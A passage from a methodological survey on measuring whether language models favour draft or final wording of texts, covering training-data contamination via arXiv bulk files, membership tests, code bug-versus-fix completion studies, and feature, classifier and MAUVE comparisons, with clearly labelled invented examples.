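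Developers' stated cutoff dates are not precise enough either. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024, while its developer states a cutoff of January 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had one, September 2023, although OpenAI gives a cutoff in mid-2024. When asked directly for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021.

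A model's training data may include some text written after the first drop. Claude Sonnet 4 still answered many questions about the period between its two drops correctly, so its training data must have covered part of that period. For a model with downloadable weights, the release date is a safe limit, because the downloaded file can't contain anything written later. Pęzik and colleagues point out that the release date is less reliable for models available only through a developer's online service.

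### Which arXiv version enters the training data

arXiv offers its papers in bulk through Amazon's storage service, and its *Bulk Access Overview* recommends the bulk files to anyone who wants more than new papers or a small selection. Klein and colleagues found that the bulk files contain only the most recent version of each paper, and had to fetch earlier versions separately from the website. arXiv's catalogue feed works the same way, according to its page *Open Archives Initiative (OAI)*.

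Several open training sets use these files. *YuLan* (2024) collected all the LaTeX files from 1990 to March 2023 for an open language model, and *K2-V2* (2025) also downloaded the LaTeX source in bulk for a more recent one. RedPajama includes about 1.5 million arXiv papers up to February 2023. Models trained on these sets have probably seen the latest version of each paper at the time of the download, or a slightly older one, since arXiv updates existing files less often than it adds new papers.

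The direction of the bias therefore depends on when the authors revised. For a download in March 2023, it would be as follows.

| When the authors posted the two versions | Version in the bulk files | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Both well before the download | The final version | Towards the final version |
| The draft before, the final version after | The draft | Towards the draft |
| Both after | Neither | None from this source |

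*Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) explains that arXiv groups its bulk files by the month of each paper's first version. A 2019 paper revised in 2024 therefore stays in the 2019 group, and anyone who goes by the group's date will mistake wording from 2024 for text that a model with a 2023 cutoff could have trained on.

Different parts of a paper may also be contaminated to different degrees. RedPajama's developers removed everything before the first section heading, usually including the abstract. But abstracts appear in many other places, and the data for *K2-V2* includes a separate collection of them. Leaving out arXiv wouldn't guarantee a clean test, since papers are also published on authors' own pages and in journals, just as Wikipedia's text reached FalconRW through other sites.

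### Ways to avoid or detect contamination

The most direct remedy is to use only texts written after the training cutoff, as Zhang and Evans did with single abstracts. For pairs, both versions must be from after the cutoff, because the model has an advantage on a draft old enough to be in its training data.

Such pairs are getting scarce. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists stated cutoffs from June 2024 for gpt-oss to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models. That leaves only a few months of text written after the cutoff for the newest models, and few papers go through two versions in that time. DeepSeek, Qwen and some other developers state no cutoff. Nemotron 3 Ultra's post-training data runs eight months later than its pretraining data, so test pairs for the base model and the assistant need different start dates.

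A clean dataset also becomes outdated as newer models have later training cutoffs. *When to Review* (2026), a paper on updating models without losing old knowledge, used TemporalWiki, a set of facts from successive Wikipedia snapshots. Every released snapshot was older than the cutoff of the paper's Llama 3.2 model, so the dataset could no longer test whether the model learned new facts.

Unpublished drafts seem to avoid this problem only if the final versions are unpublished too. A private draft paired with a published article is the worst combination, because the model could have trained only on the article, which would always bias the test towards the final version. Suitable pairs might come from internal reports or coursework that never went online. Once researchers release a collection of these pairs, later models may train on it.

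A third option is to use a model whose training data anyone can search, such as Olmo 3 or Pythia. The researcher searches the data for both versions of each pair and keeps only the pairs where neither appears. The search should use short runs of words from the edited passages, because the rest of the text is the same in both versions. An exact search for a whole document would also miss copies with different spacing or reference numbers. However, old papers that are missing from such a large collection may be unusual in other ways, and the result would apply only to models with open data.

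When a model's training data is not public, a researcher may use a membership test, which estimates from the model's behaviour whether the data included a given text. Most of these tests rely on perplexity and, as Cheng and colleagues note, assume that each text has only one version. A test might correctly indicate that a model was trained on a paper without showing whether the model saw the draft or the final version.

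Such a test is also hard to validate. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* used arXiv papers from RedPajama as examples of training texts and about 155,000 papers from March 2023 onwards as examples of unseen ones. Every unseen paper is newer than every training text, so a program could tell the groups apart by their topics and terminology even if the model had memorised nothing.

Membership tests have an even more basic flaw when used to compare versions. If finished prose is more predictable to a model, final versions will have low perplexity, and a test based on perplexity will flag them as training texts whether or not the model was trained on them. A researcher who discards the flagged pairs will discard the evidence of that predictability. Membership tests may help to identify texts that a model can reproduce at length, but they are a poor filter for studies that measure small differences.

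### Comparing pairs from before and after the cutoff

A researcher can use old pairs to estimate how much memory contributes, rather than discarding them. In a hypothetical study, 200 papers have both versions dated before the model's cutoff, and another 200 have both dated after it. The final versions score better by an average of 0.050 bits per byte in the older group and 0.020 in the newer one.

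Let $t_{\text{old}}$ and $t_{\text{new}}$ be the preferences the model would show in the two groups without any memory, and $m$ the advantage that memory gives to the older final versions. Then $t_{\text{old}} + m = 0.050$ and $t_{\text{new}} = 0.020$, so

$$m = 0.030 + (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})$$

Memory accounts for exactly 0.030 only if $t_{\text{new}} = t_{\text{old}}$, meaning that the model would have favoured the final versions equally in both groups if it had trained on none of them. The estimate is also imprecise. With a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.010 to 0.050.

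The assumption could easily fail because researchers have had more time to revise the older papers. A paper from 2019 may have gone through peer review and several rounds of revision, while one from last spring may have a second version that fixes a few sentences. If more revision produces a stronger preference, $t_{\text{old}}$ is larger than $t_{\text{new}}$, and memory explains less than 0.030. Using only papers whose authors posted the last version within, say, 90 days of the first would make the groups more alike.

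Papers with a draft from before the cutoff and a final version from after it provide a check, because memory should favor the draft. If memory adds 0.030 for whichever version the model has seen, and the underlying preference for the final version is 0.020, the average for these papers should be −0.010. An average near 0.020 would count against memory as the explanation.

Another check is to score the same pairs with a method that memory can't affect. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) found that models did worse on Wikipedia articles from 2024, after their training ended, but so did a simple word-matching program, by a slightly larger proportion. An article's date should make no difference to that program, so something else made the new articles harder, which was that fewer other articles linked to them. Without the program's scores, the models' drop could have been mistaken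 for a sign that they had relied on memory.

For pairs of versions, an older model trained before any of the papers appeared could serve this purpose. In the invented study, it might give these results.

| Preference for final versions (bits per byte) | Older pairs | Newer pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Older model, trained on neither group | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

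The older model can't have memorised any of these texts, so its difference of 0.010 must come from the papers themselves or from chance. Subtracting it leaves 0.020 for memory. This assumes that the differences between old and new papers would affect both models in the same way, which is more plausible for models of similar size and training than for a small early model and a large recent one.

### Final versions that a model helped to write

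The model can't have memorized pairs from after its training cutoff, but a model may have helped write them. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, any author can paste in a paragraph and ask for a more polished one. The final version may then resemble a model's output for that reason, and a high score for that version would be weak evidence of how people revise.

Testing a different model from the one the author used doesn't solve this, because text from one model can be unusually predictable to another. *Voice Under Revision* showed this with GPT-2's scores for the rewritten stories.

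A minority of authors who used a model could produce the whole result. Suppose a quarter of the 200 newer papers were revised with a model and their final versions score better by 0.080 bits per byte, while the other three quarters show no difference between versions. The average would be 0.25 × 0.080, or 0.020, as in the study above, and would look like a modest general preference for finished human prose even though none existed. The median would be close to zero, so a researcher should publish the whole distribution. Even a cluster of large differences would not prove that a model was used, because some authors rewrite heavily by themselves.

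The bias can also favour the draft. If an author has a model write the first version and then corrects it by hand, the draft will be closer to the model's output than the final version is.

The affected papers are difficult to remove. Authors may not mention that they used a model, and a detector that relies on perplexity would flag final versions for being predictable, which is the same error the membership tests make. Individual phrases are also weak evidence. For example, "rather than" is more common in the latest versions of arXiv papers than in the first versions, but people can pick up a phrase from each other as well as from a model.

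### Designs that avoid both problems

Both versions must date from after the model's training cutoff to rule out memorization, and should date from before November 2022 to rule out help from a chatbot. No published pair can meet both conditions if the model's training data extends past that month, as it does for all current models with stated cutoffs. Restricting a study to recent pairs therefore replaces the bias from memorization with a bias of unknown size from chatbot-assisted writing.

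The simplest way to avoid both problems is to test an old model. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo trained on data that ends in 2020, so they can't have memorised pairs from January 2021 to October 2022, which also predate ChatGPT. Some authors already had writing assistants in that period (Langsmith dates from 2020), but far fewer people used them. However, these models are small and out of date, and a preference found in Pythia may not hold for a current system.

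Training new models on old data gives more control. Li and colleagues trained a series of models from scratch on Common Crawl, each with all the data up to a fixed date, including January 2021, January 2023 and July 2024. Someone who repeated their procedure could score the same pairs from 2021 and 2022 with the January 2021 model, which had seen neither version, and the July 2024 model, which might have seen either. Using the same pairs prevents differences between old and new papers from affecting the comparison. However, the later model is trained on more text, so part of any difference in scores could come from its greater ability. These models are also small, with at most three billion parameters.

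The same idea works with much older texts. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on single historical periods. Such a model could score an author's manuscript and printed edition from a later period that still predates chatbots. The study tested for leakage, meaning familiarity with word senses that appeared only after the model's period. Stronger models seemed to show more leakage, perhaps because new senses develop from old ones and a good model can partly predict them. A high leakage score therefore doesn't prove that later text got into the training data.

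arXiv would suit this approach well, but the existing models have the wrong design. *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (2024) presents AnnualBERT, a series of models trained on the full text of 1.75 million arXiv papers from 1990 to 2020. They fill in masked words using the text on both sides, so they don't provide the left-to-right probabilities that the test requires. A researcher would have to train ordinary language models on the same papers, and would need the version that existed in each year instead of the latest one.

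None of these designs can test a current commercial model. Testing one requires either unpublished pairs from before November 2022 or new texts from writers observed working without an assistant. Keystroke recording can confirm that the writers typed and revised the text themselves, but it can't rule out copying from another screen. Either way, the samples will be small. With the standard deviation of 0.10 from the invented study, 50 pairs would give a 95% interval of about ±0.028 bits per byte, which is too wide to detect a preference of 0.020.

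## Letting the model continue from text that both versions share

Another way to compare a draft with its final version is to give the model the opening they share, stopping just before an edit, then sample one or more continuations and record whether each begins with the draft's wording, the final version's wording or neither. This method works even when a developer's service returns text but no probabilities.

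If the program draws tokens strictly according to the model's probabilities, the results of sampling will match those of scoring as the number of continuations grows. In the earlier invented example, "works much" had a log-probability of −7.0 and its replacement "is clearly" had −6.6. The model would write the first phrase in about 9 of 10,000 continuations and the second in about 14. Scoring finds that ratio with far less computation. Sampling is useful because people can read the other 9,977 continuations, and because it can measure the effect of settings that discard improbable tokens.

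The published results come from tests on computer code. Public repositories keep the code from before and after a bug fix, so the buggy line can serve as the draft and the fixed line as the final version.

### Where to stop the text

The opening must be identical in both versions, because a model's continuation depends heavily on the text before it. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took half-finished solutions to programming problems and reversed one operator in each, such as changing a plus to a minus. A two-billion-parameter CodeGen model produced working programs 54.9% of the time from the original openings and 3.1% of the time from the altered ones, which is lower than its 9.3% success rate with no partial solution.

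Earlier edits in a paper can steer a continuation too, just as they can change the scores.

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) began with 63,923 fixes of single-statement bugs from 1,000 popular Java projects. They removed every fix that came with other changes, because a variable that exists only in the buggy file, for example, could steer the model towards the bug. That left 34,595 fixes, and removing duplicates left 16,899.

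Even a description of one version can bias the result. In a second experiment, Jesse and colleagues inserted an automatically generated comment above the point where the model had to continue. When the comment was generated from code containing the fixed line, the larger version of OpenAI's code model Codex produced 5,329 known bugs and 5,149 known fixes. With a comment generated from code containing the buggy line, it produced 6,072 and 3,880. Researchers testing prose should therefore leave out abstracts, headings and summaries that belong to only one version.

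### Deciding what counts as a match

The strictest rule is exact matching. Jesse and colleagues had each model write 64 tokens and counted a match only if the output contained the whole buggy or fixed statement, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Two people applying this rule will always get the same counts, but it misses equivalent code that is written differently, as when a model wrote the number 1 where the programmer had used a named constant with the value 1.

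The researchers read 401 unmatched completions from each of three model families to see how much the rule missed. For Codex, they judged 19 equivalent to the fix, 14 equivalent to the bug and about 90% simply wrong. For CodeGen, they judged 28 equivalent to the fix and 10 to the bug. Agreement among the readers was only fair for Codex (0.40, where 1 is perfect), even though the code had a known purpose.

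In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) gave the coding assistant Copilot the code that preceded 153 known security flaws. Its suggestions matched the flawed code exactly in 35 cases, the fix in 31 and neither in 87. Three graduate students then compared each unmatched suggestion with the two versions, shown in random order and without labels, and judged which one it resembled in function and logic. By majority vote, they matched 16 more suggestions to the flawed code and 8 more to the fix. This raised the flawed code's share of the matches from 53% to 57%, whereas the equivalents that Jesse and colleagues found more often matched the fix. So a researcher can't assume that exact matching always errs in the same direction.

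Similarity scores are a cheaper way to deal with near misses. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, compared the first line that a model wrote, $s$, with each historical line, $t$. Written out from their description, the score is

$$\text{proximity}(s,t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{LCS}(s,t)}{M} + 1 - \frac{\text{LED}(s,t)}{M}\right)$$

where LCS is the length of the longest series of symbols that occurs in both lines in the same order, LED is the edit distance, and $M$ is the length of the longer line. Identical lines score 1. If the output scores below 0.4 against both versions, it counts as neither. Otherwise it counts as close to the version with the higher score.

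This works less well for prose, as a small example shows. To keep the arithmetic short, it counts words instead of characters.

| Text | Score against the draft | Score against the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Draft: "works much better than the baseline" | 1 | 0.67 |
| Final version: "is clearly better than the baseline" | 0.67 | 1 |
| Output 1: "is much better than the baseline" | 0.83 | 0.83 |
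| Output 2: "is no better than the baseline" | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Output 1 is equally close to the first draft and the final version, but the five categories that Guo and colleagues defined don't include ties. Output 2 scores as close to the final version although it says the opposite. Most of each score comes from the phrase "better than the baseline", which both versions share, so a researcher should score only the words that differ and have people check the meaning.

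Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers check 300 completions, and their choices agreed with the formula 83.7% of the time. The formula correctly classified 38 of 41 completions close to the bug but only 76 of 103 close to the fix, so it may understate how often the models produced completions close to the fix.

### How often the models wrote the earlier version

Jesse and colleagues took one completion per site from each of nine models. These are six of them.

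| Model | Known bug | Known fix | Neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million parameters | 3,429 | 1,635 | 11,835 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex, smaller version | 3,775 | 1,833 | 11,291 | 2.06 |
| Codex, larger version | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |

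The finding that models produced twice as many bugs as fixes is true of Codex and the smallest models but not of the largest CodeGen model. Between 55% and 70% of completions matched neither version. If the hand-checked samples are representative, also counting equivalent completions would lower the ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to about 1.75 for the larger Codex, and from 1.30 to about 1.15 for the largest CodeGen.

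Guo and colleagues got a more even result. They started with Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java defects, and kept the 546 whose fixes modified existing lines instead of only adding or deleting code.

| Model | Identical to fix | Identical to bug | Close to fix | Close to bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 26 | 32 | 185 |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 101 | 87 | 142 |
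| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 107 | 95 | 218 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57 | 42 | 76 | 105 | 266 |
| Gemma-7B | 34 | 18 | 88 | 102 | 304 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 31 | 27 | 64 | 88 | 333 |
| CodeGen-350M | 30 | 26 | 97 | 119 | 274 |

The headline averages of 151 correct and 149 buggy completions per model include both identical and close matches. If only identical matches are counted, the seven models together produced the fix 495 times and the bug 415 times. Guo and colleagues state that 44.44% of the buggy completions were identical to the historical bug, but the counts in their table give 415 of 1,043, or about 40%.

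For GPT-4o the share was 82.61%, which they take as a sign that it memorised buggy code. But 151 of its 177 completions on the side of the fix (85%) were also identical to the historical line. GPT-4o usually reproduced one version exactly or wrote something unrelated, so the high percentage isn't evidence that it prefers bugs.

It may be evidence of memory, however. As a control, Guo and colleagues had the models complete 546 ordinary lines of similar structure, mostly from the same files. Six of the seven models reproduced ordinary lines more often than they reproduced the bug and the fix combined. GPT-4o did the reverse, exactly matching either the bug or the fix at 55% of the bug sites but only 34% of the ordinary lines. On a second collection, of faults from October 2021 to September 2023, its exact matches fell to 17%, and fixes outnumbered bugs by 212 to 117.

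Both studies tested a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters. Bugs made up 66% of its exact matches in Jesse and colleagues' study and 46% (26 of 56) in Guo and colleagues' study. The second figure has a 95% interval of about 33% to 60%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The prompts and matching rules differed, and the two groups may have used different editions of the model, but the choice of sites probably matters too. A ratio of bugs to fixes therefore describes a model's behavior on a particular collection, not in general.

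### A replication from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with the leading models of 2026. The closest replication, *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026), uses the same 16,899 pairs with StarCoder2, Mellum and SmolLM3, which have between 3 and 15 billion parameters. The researchers needed models trained on public data so they could search it for both versions of each pair. Reasoning models have also rarely been tested this way. Guo and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1, which reproduced 76 fixes and 65 bugs.

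Al-Kaswan and colleagues took five completions per site, and all the models they report on matched the bug at many more sites than the fix. Having only the bug in the training data made bug matches more common. But bug matches also outnumbered fix matches among the 11,286 pairs (67% of the total) for which the search found neither version, so memory of the tested line can't fully explain the result. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) points to another likely cause, that models learn common human mistakes from the code they train on. A model can then repeat a typical mistake in a line that wasn't in its training data.

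Scoring the same pairs gave a different result. Where neither version was in the training data, perplexity favoured the fix in 56% to 58% of pairs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the models have learned that the fix is more probable but can still produce the bug when they sample. There may be a simpler explanation, because the fixes in this collection tend to be longer. The total probability of a series of tokens determines how often the model writes it, and a longer series can have a lower total even when its perplexity is also lower, as with the misspelling "comittee".

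Generation counts also include only sites where at least one version is probable enough to appear, while scoring covers every site. Anyone who runs both tests should compare total probabilities at the same sites before concluding that the tests disagree.

### Sites where somebody made a mistake

These studies include only sites where a programmer made a mistake, which makes the rates hard to interpret. In a hypothetical project, programmers fill in 1,000 easy places, where they err 1% of the time, and 100 difficult ones, where they err half the time. A researcher who collects the fixes will have about 10 easy sites and 50 difficult ones.

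If a second programmer of equal skill completes the same 60 sites, we should expect about 25 mistakes, or 42%. Over the whole project, the same person would make mistakes in only 5.5% of places. So a model that writes the bug at 42% of the collected sites could have the same overall error rate as the people who wrote the code.

Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, because it repeated the original flaw in only a third of cases. The original developers had introduced a flaw in every case, but only because the researchers selected cases where they had. To compare the model with people, researchers would have to give other programmers the same openings. The same problem affects the claim by Jesse and colleagues that Codex "avoided" 13.41% of the bugs.

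Somebody also had to notice each bug before it could enter the collection. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the collection under-represents bugs that programmers corrected within a few commits. The bugs in it had survived testing and perhaps review, so they were plausible code, which a model is more likely to produce than obvious slips. Similar bugs remain unnoticed in finished code, so a model trained only on the latest version of every file would still learn some of them. A bug match is therefore weaker evidence of draft-like writing than it appears.

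Prose has an equivalent problem, because edit sites are where an author was dissatisfied. A phrase the author left alone is the same in both versions, so it is never tested. A model that favours the draft at edit sites tends to make the same first choices as authors in passages they later changed. It may still write like the final version in the rest of the paper, where both versions agree.

### From code to sentences

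The bigger difference between code and prose is that code usually has a correct answer. Tests can show that the fixed line works and the buggy one doesn't, but no test can show that "is clearly better" is right and "works much better" is wrong. In prose, a match with the draft is therefore a sign of resemblance, not an error. Code also restricts the choice of words, because the variables already exist and the grammar is rigid. This helps to explain why models reproduced either the buggy or the fixed statement at 30% to 45% of the sites that Jesse and colleagues tested. An author can continue a sentence in thousands of acceptable ways, so exact matches in prose should be much rarer.

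With these limits in mind, a researcher could adapt the design to arXiv papers or Wikipedia articles as follows.

1. Select edits that change wording and leave the facts alone, such as those with the "language" label in arXivEdits. On Wikipedia, discard pairs in which a name, date or number changed.
2. Apply any earlier edits in the sentence to the draft, so that both versions have the same opening. If earlier paragraphs differ too, start the opening after the last difference, or run the test once with each version's preceding text.
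3. Stop just before the first word that differs. In the example sentence the opening would end "on 40 long documents, and it". It should not end with a space, because many models' tokens include the space before a word.
4. Sample the same number of continuations at every site, with a base model and no instructions.
5. Count a match only if the continuation contains all the edited words and the next word that both versions share. For the example, that means "works much better" or "is clearly better".
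6. Have judges who don't know which version is which read a random sample of the rest.

The fifth step matters most when the author only added words. Suppose the draft reads "The method is fast." and the final version reads "The method is fast on short texts." After the opening "The method is fast", a full stop matches the draft and "on short texts" matches the final version. The model will nearly always match the draft, because a full stop is easier to predict than three particular words. Additions and deletions therefore need separate analysis, as they do in scoring. Guo and colleagues excluded them, but doing so in a study of prose would discard many of the changes authors make.

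Taking several continuations per site requires a rule for combining them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues counted a site as a bug match if at least one of its five completions matched the bug and none matched the fix, and they put sites that matched both in a separate group. Results under this rule depend on the number of samples, since more attempts produce more matches. The average share of continuations that match each version is easier to interpret.

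The test should also report results separately for each kind of edit. Guo and colleagues found that completions favoured the fix by 2.6 to 1 in variable declarations and the bug by 2.1 to 1 in calls to other code, though the totals were almost equal. In prose, completions could likewise favour final versions in grammar and drafts in stock phrases, yet tie overall.

### Reading the result of 1,000 edit sites

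Suppose a model writes one continuation at each of 1,000 edit sites from 1,000 different papers. The results are invented.

| Continuation | Sites | Share of all sites | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the draft | 60 | 6% | 60% |
| Matches the final version | 40 | 4% | 40% |
| Matches neither | 900 | 90% | |

The draft accounts for 60% of the matches. With 100 matches, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of

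$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}}$$

or about 50% to 70%. Before rounding, the lower end is 50.4%, so the result seems to exclude an even split. An exact calculation puts the lower end at 49.7%, which doesn't. The honest reading is that the matches lean towards drafts but could be a coincidence.

The model reproduced the draft's wording at 6% of the sites, so it would be wrong to report that it "writes like a draft 60% of the time". Those sites are also not typical. A model can reproduce the exact words only where they are fairly predictable, so the 100 matches will mostly involve stock phrases and short substitutions, and they provide little evidence about sentences that an author restructured.

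Some of the 900 other continuations will paraphrase the draft or the final version, and others will make a different point, which may be as good as the author's or may be nonsense. They are not failures, nor are they evidence that the model's writing lies halfway between the two versions. Even a slight lean toward one version among the paraphrases could outweigh all the exact matches. For instance, judges might read 200 of the 900 and find 20 equivalent to the draft and 40 equivalent to the final version. Scaled up to all 900, that is 90 and 180. Adding the exact matches gives 150 for the draft and 220 for the final version, so the model's continuations now match final versions more often, by 59% to 41%.

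To learn whether 900 is a high number, the researcher needs people to continue the same openings. If other scientists, writing quickly and without revising, also match neither version at about 900 sites, the model's figure is normal for anyone who doesn't know what the author had in mind. Their first attempts would also give a baseline for the model's 60 draft matches and 40 final matches. If they matched the draft at 60 sites and the final version at only 10, that would suggest the model's wording is more finished than a human first attempt, even though the model matched the draft more often than the final version.

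## Comparing whole generated texts with collections of drafts and final versions

When a model continues from a shared opening, most of what it writes matches neither version, so the continuation test makes little use of it. A researcher can instead compare a set of the model's texts with a set of drafts and a set of final versions, without looking for particular phrases. This also captures qualities that don't show at any single edit site, such as a rambling order or a point made three times. The comparison can use a list of measured features, a trained classifier, or a measure of distance between whole collections.

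### Making the collections comparable

A model writing about cooking will use different words from people writing about self-driving cars, whatever stage their drafts have reached. ArgRewrite V.2 lets researchers avoid this problem by giving the model the same task as the 86 writers. Published papers and stories come without instructions, so in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) created them from the published text. They took about 1,200 paragraphs, most of them fiction from The New Yorker, had GPT-4o turn each one into an open question, and kept 1,057 questions after checking them by hand. Three models then answered the questions. In a test of drafts and final versions, the question should draw only on content that both versions share, because otherwise it could give the model an idea that the author had only while revising.

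The researcher also needs to match length, because the ArgRewrite essays grew longer on average with each draft, and a model's long essay could look finished because of its length alone. The researcher can ask the model for essays of the same lengths as the human ones, or cut every text to its first 400 words, although cutting removes the conclusions. Headings, bullet points and bold type also need to be removed if the human texts don't have them.

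### Profiles of measurable features

For a feature profile, the researcher picks features that people tend to change when they revise and measures them in every text. Errors, hedges (words such as "may" and "suggests") and repeated phrases become rates per 1,000 words, and sentence length is an average. If $D$, $F$ and $M$ are the averages for the drafts, the final versions and the model's texts, the model's position on each feature is

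$$\text{position} = \frac{M - D}{F - D}$$

The position is 0 if the model's average equals the drafts' average and 1 if it equals the final versions' average. Here is an invented profile.

| Feature | Drafts | Final versions | Model | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 words | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Words per sentence | 24 | 21 | 22.5 | 0.5 |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 9 | 12 | 6 | −1.0 |
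| Repeated four-word phrases per 1,000 words | 10 | 6 | 9 | 0.25 |

On two features, the model's texts fall outside the range between the human drafts and final versions. They contain fewer errors than even the final versions, which puts them beyond the final end. They also contain less hedging than the drafts, and because the writers hedged more as they revised, this puts them beyond the draft end. The average of the four positions, about 0.3, hides both results and would suggest that the model writes somewhat like a draft.

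Sung, Csuros and Sung (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing*, provide real figures of this kind, although their models corrected texts rather than writing new ones. They used 656 essays by 328 Asian college students learning English, and professionally proofread versions of them. Three models then proofread the same originals. The table shows the change from the original essay in units of the variation that remained after their statistical analysis, which work much like standard deviations.

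| Feature | Proofreaders | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly neighbouring words go together | +1.80 | +3.30 | +3.17 | +3.03 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +0.18 | +2.20 | +2.63 | +3.41 |
| Concreteness of words | +0.02 | −0.83 | −0.67 | −1.11 |
| Abstract nouns formed from other words | +0.40 | +1.05 | +0.71 | +1.47 |
| "Be" as a main verb | +0.12 | −0.63 | −0.47 | −0.94 |

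The proofreaders and the models changed the first feature in the same direction, but the models changed it 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. For variety of vocabulary, the formula would give the models values of 12 to 19. These values mean little because the proofreaders hardly changed that feature, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. When drafts and final versions have nearly the same average, it is better to report the plain difference and say that the model changed something that human revisers leave alone.

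The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. The proofreaders were told not to rewrite the essays or add content, but the models' prompt didn't include this instruction. Sung and colleagues also kept only 15 of their original 192 features, mainly because those 15 differed clearly between the groups, so the table shows features on which the models stand out. The proofreaders also differed from one another. When all five corrected the same eight essays, the average number of words they edited ranged from 40 to 60.

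### Training a classifier on drafts and final versions

A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to label new ones, can pick up combinations of features that a profile misses because nobody thought to measure them. The procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the documents into a training set and a test set, and keep both versions of each document in the same set.
2. Train the classifier on the drafts and final versions in the training set. None of the model's texts belong here.
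3. Run it on the drafts and final versions in the test set, and record how often it gives each group the label "final".
4. Run the same classifier on texts that the model wrote from the instructions for the test documents.

Splitting the corpus into training and test sets is easy to get wrong because a draft and its final version share most of their sentences. If the draft of a paper about bees is in the training set and its final version is in the test set, the classifier may label the final version a draft because of its topic. If passages from one final version are in both sets, the classifier may label the test passages correctly for the same reason, which would inflate its measured accuracy. All of an author's documents should go into the same set.

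Suppose the classifier labels 30% of the held-out drafts, 70% of the held-out final versions and 90% of the model's texts as final. Even a collection made up entirely of ordinary final versions should get that label only about 70% of the time, so it would be misleading to report that the model's writing is "90% final".

To see what the figure implies, suppose the model's texts were a mixture, with a share $w$ resembling final versions and the rest resembling drafts. The classifier would then label as final a share of

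$$0.30\,(1 - w) + 0.70\,w$$

Setting this equal to 0.90 gives

$$w = \frac{0.90 - 0.30}{0.70 - 0.30} = 1.5$$

A share can't be 150%, so no mixture of the two human collections could produce this result. The model's texts lie beyond the final versions on the scale from draft to final version. This calculation uses the same position formula as before, with the classifier's label as the feature.

Chance could also push the result above 1. If we treat the groups as independent, the 95% interval around 1.5 runs from about 1.2 to 1.8 with 200 texts in each group. With 50 in each, it runs from about 0.96 to 2.04, which barely includes 1, so the result could still come from an ordinary collection of final versions.

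The most likely cause of such a result is a feature that authors use slightly more when they revise and that the model uses heavily. For example, the final versions might contain slightly more linking words such as "moreover" than the drafts, and the model might use one in every paragraph. A reader might still find the model's essays no more finished than the drafts. The researcher can look for the cause by removing one group of features at a time and retraining the classifier.

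A value of $w$ between 0 and 1 can have several explanations. For example, $w$ would be 0.5 if the classifier labelled half of the model's texts as final. Half of the texts might resemble drafts and half final versions, or every text might lie in between. The texts might also resemble neither, since the classifier has to give every text one of its two labels. A second classifier, trained to tell the model's texts from all the human ones, can help check for this last possibility. If it is nearly always right, the model's texts have something in common that both human collections lack.

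### Measuring the distance between collections

Classifiers and profiles usually treat texts one at a time, whereas a distance between collections also depends on how varied each collection is. If a model wrote the same excellent essay 86 times, a classifier might label every copy as final, but the set would lack the variety of 86 essays by different people.

MAUVE, a widely used measure of this kind, first uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then sorts all the texts into clusters and calculates the share of each collection in each cluster. This invented example has only three clusters.

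| Collection | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Final versions | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Model's texts | 10% | 20% | 70% |

To compare two rows, $P$ and $Q$, the program blends them into an average row $R$ and measures how far each is from the blend. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{R_i}$$

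where $i$ runs over the clusters. With an equal blend, the average of $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R)$ and $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, R)$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no cluster in common. MAUVE repeats the comparison for blends in many proportions, plots the results as a curve, and reports the area under it. Its scale runs the other way, so that 1 means identical collections.

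In the example, the model's texts are better described as unlike either the drafts or the final versions. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.31 from the drafts and 0.20 from the final versions, but the divergence between the drafts and the final versions is only 0.016. The model's texts are therefore about twelve times as far from the final versions as the drafts are. Readers who saw only the first two distances would conclude that the model writes more like final versions, so a researcher should publish all three. A fourth distance, between two random halves of the final versions, shows how large a distance chance alone can produce.

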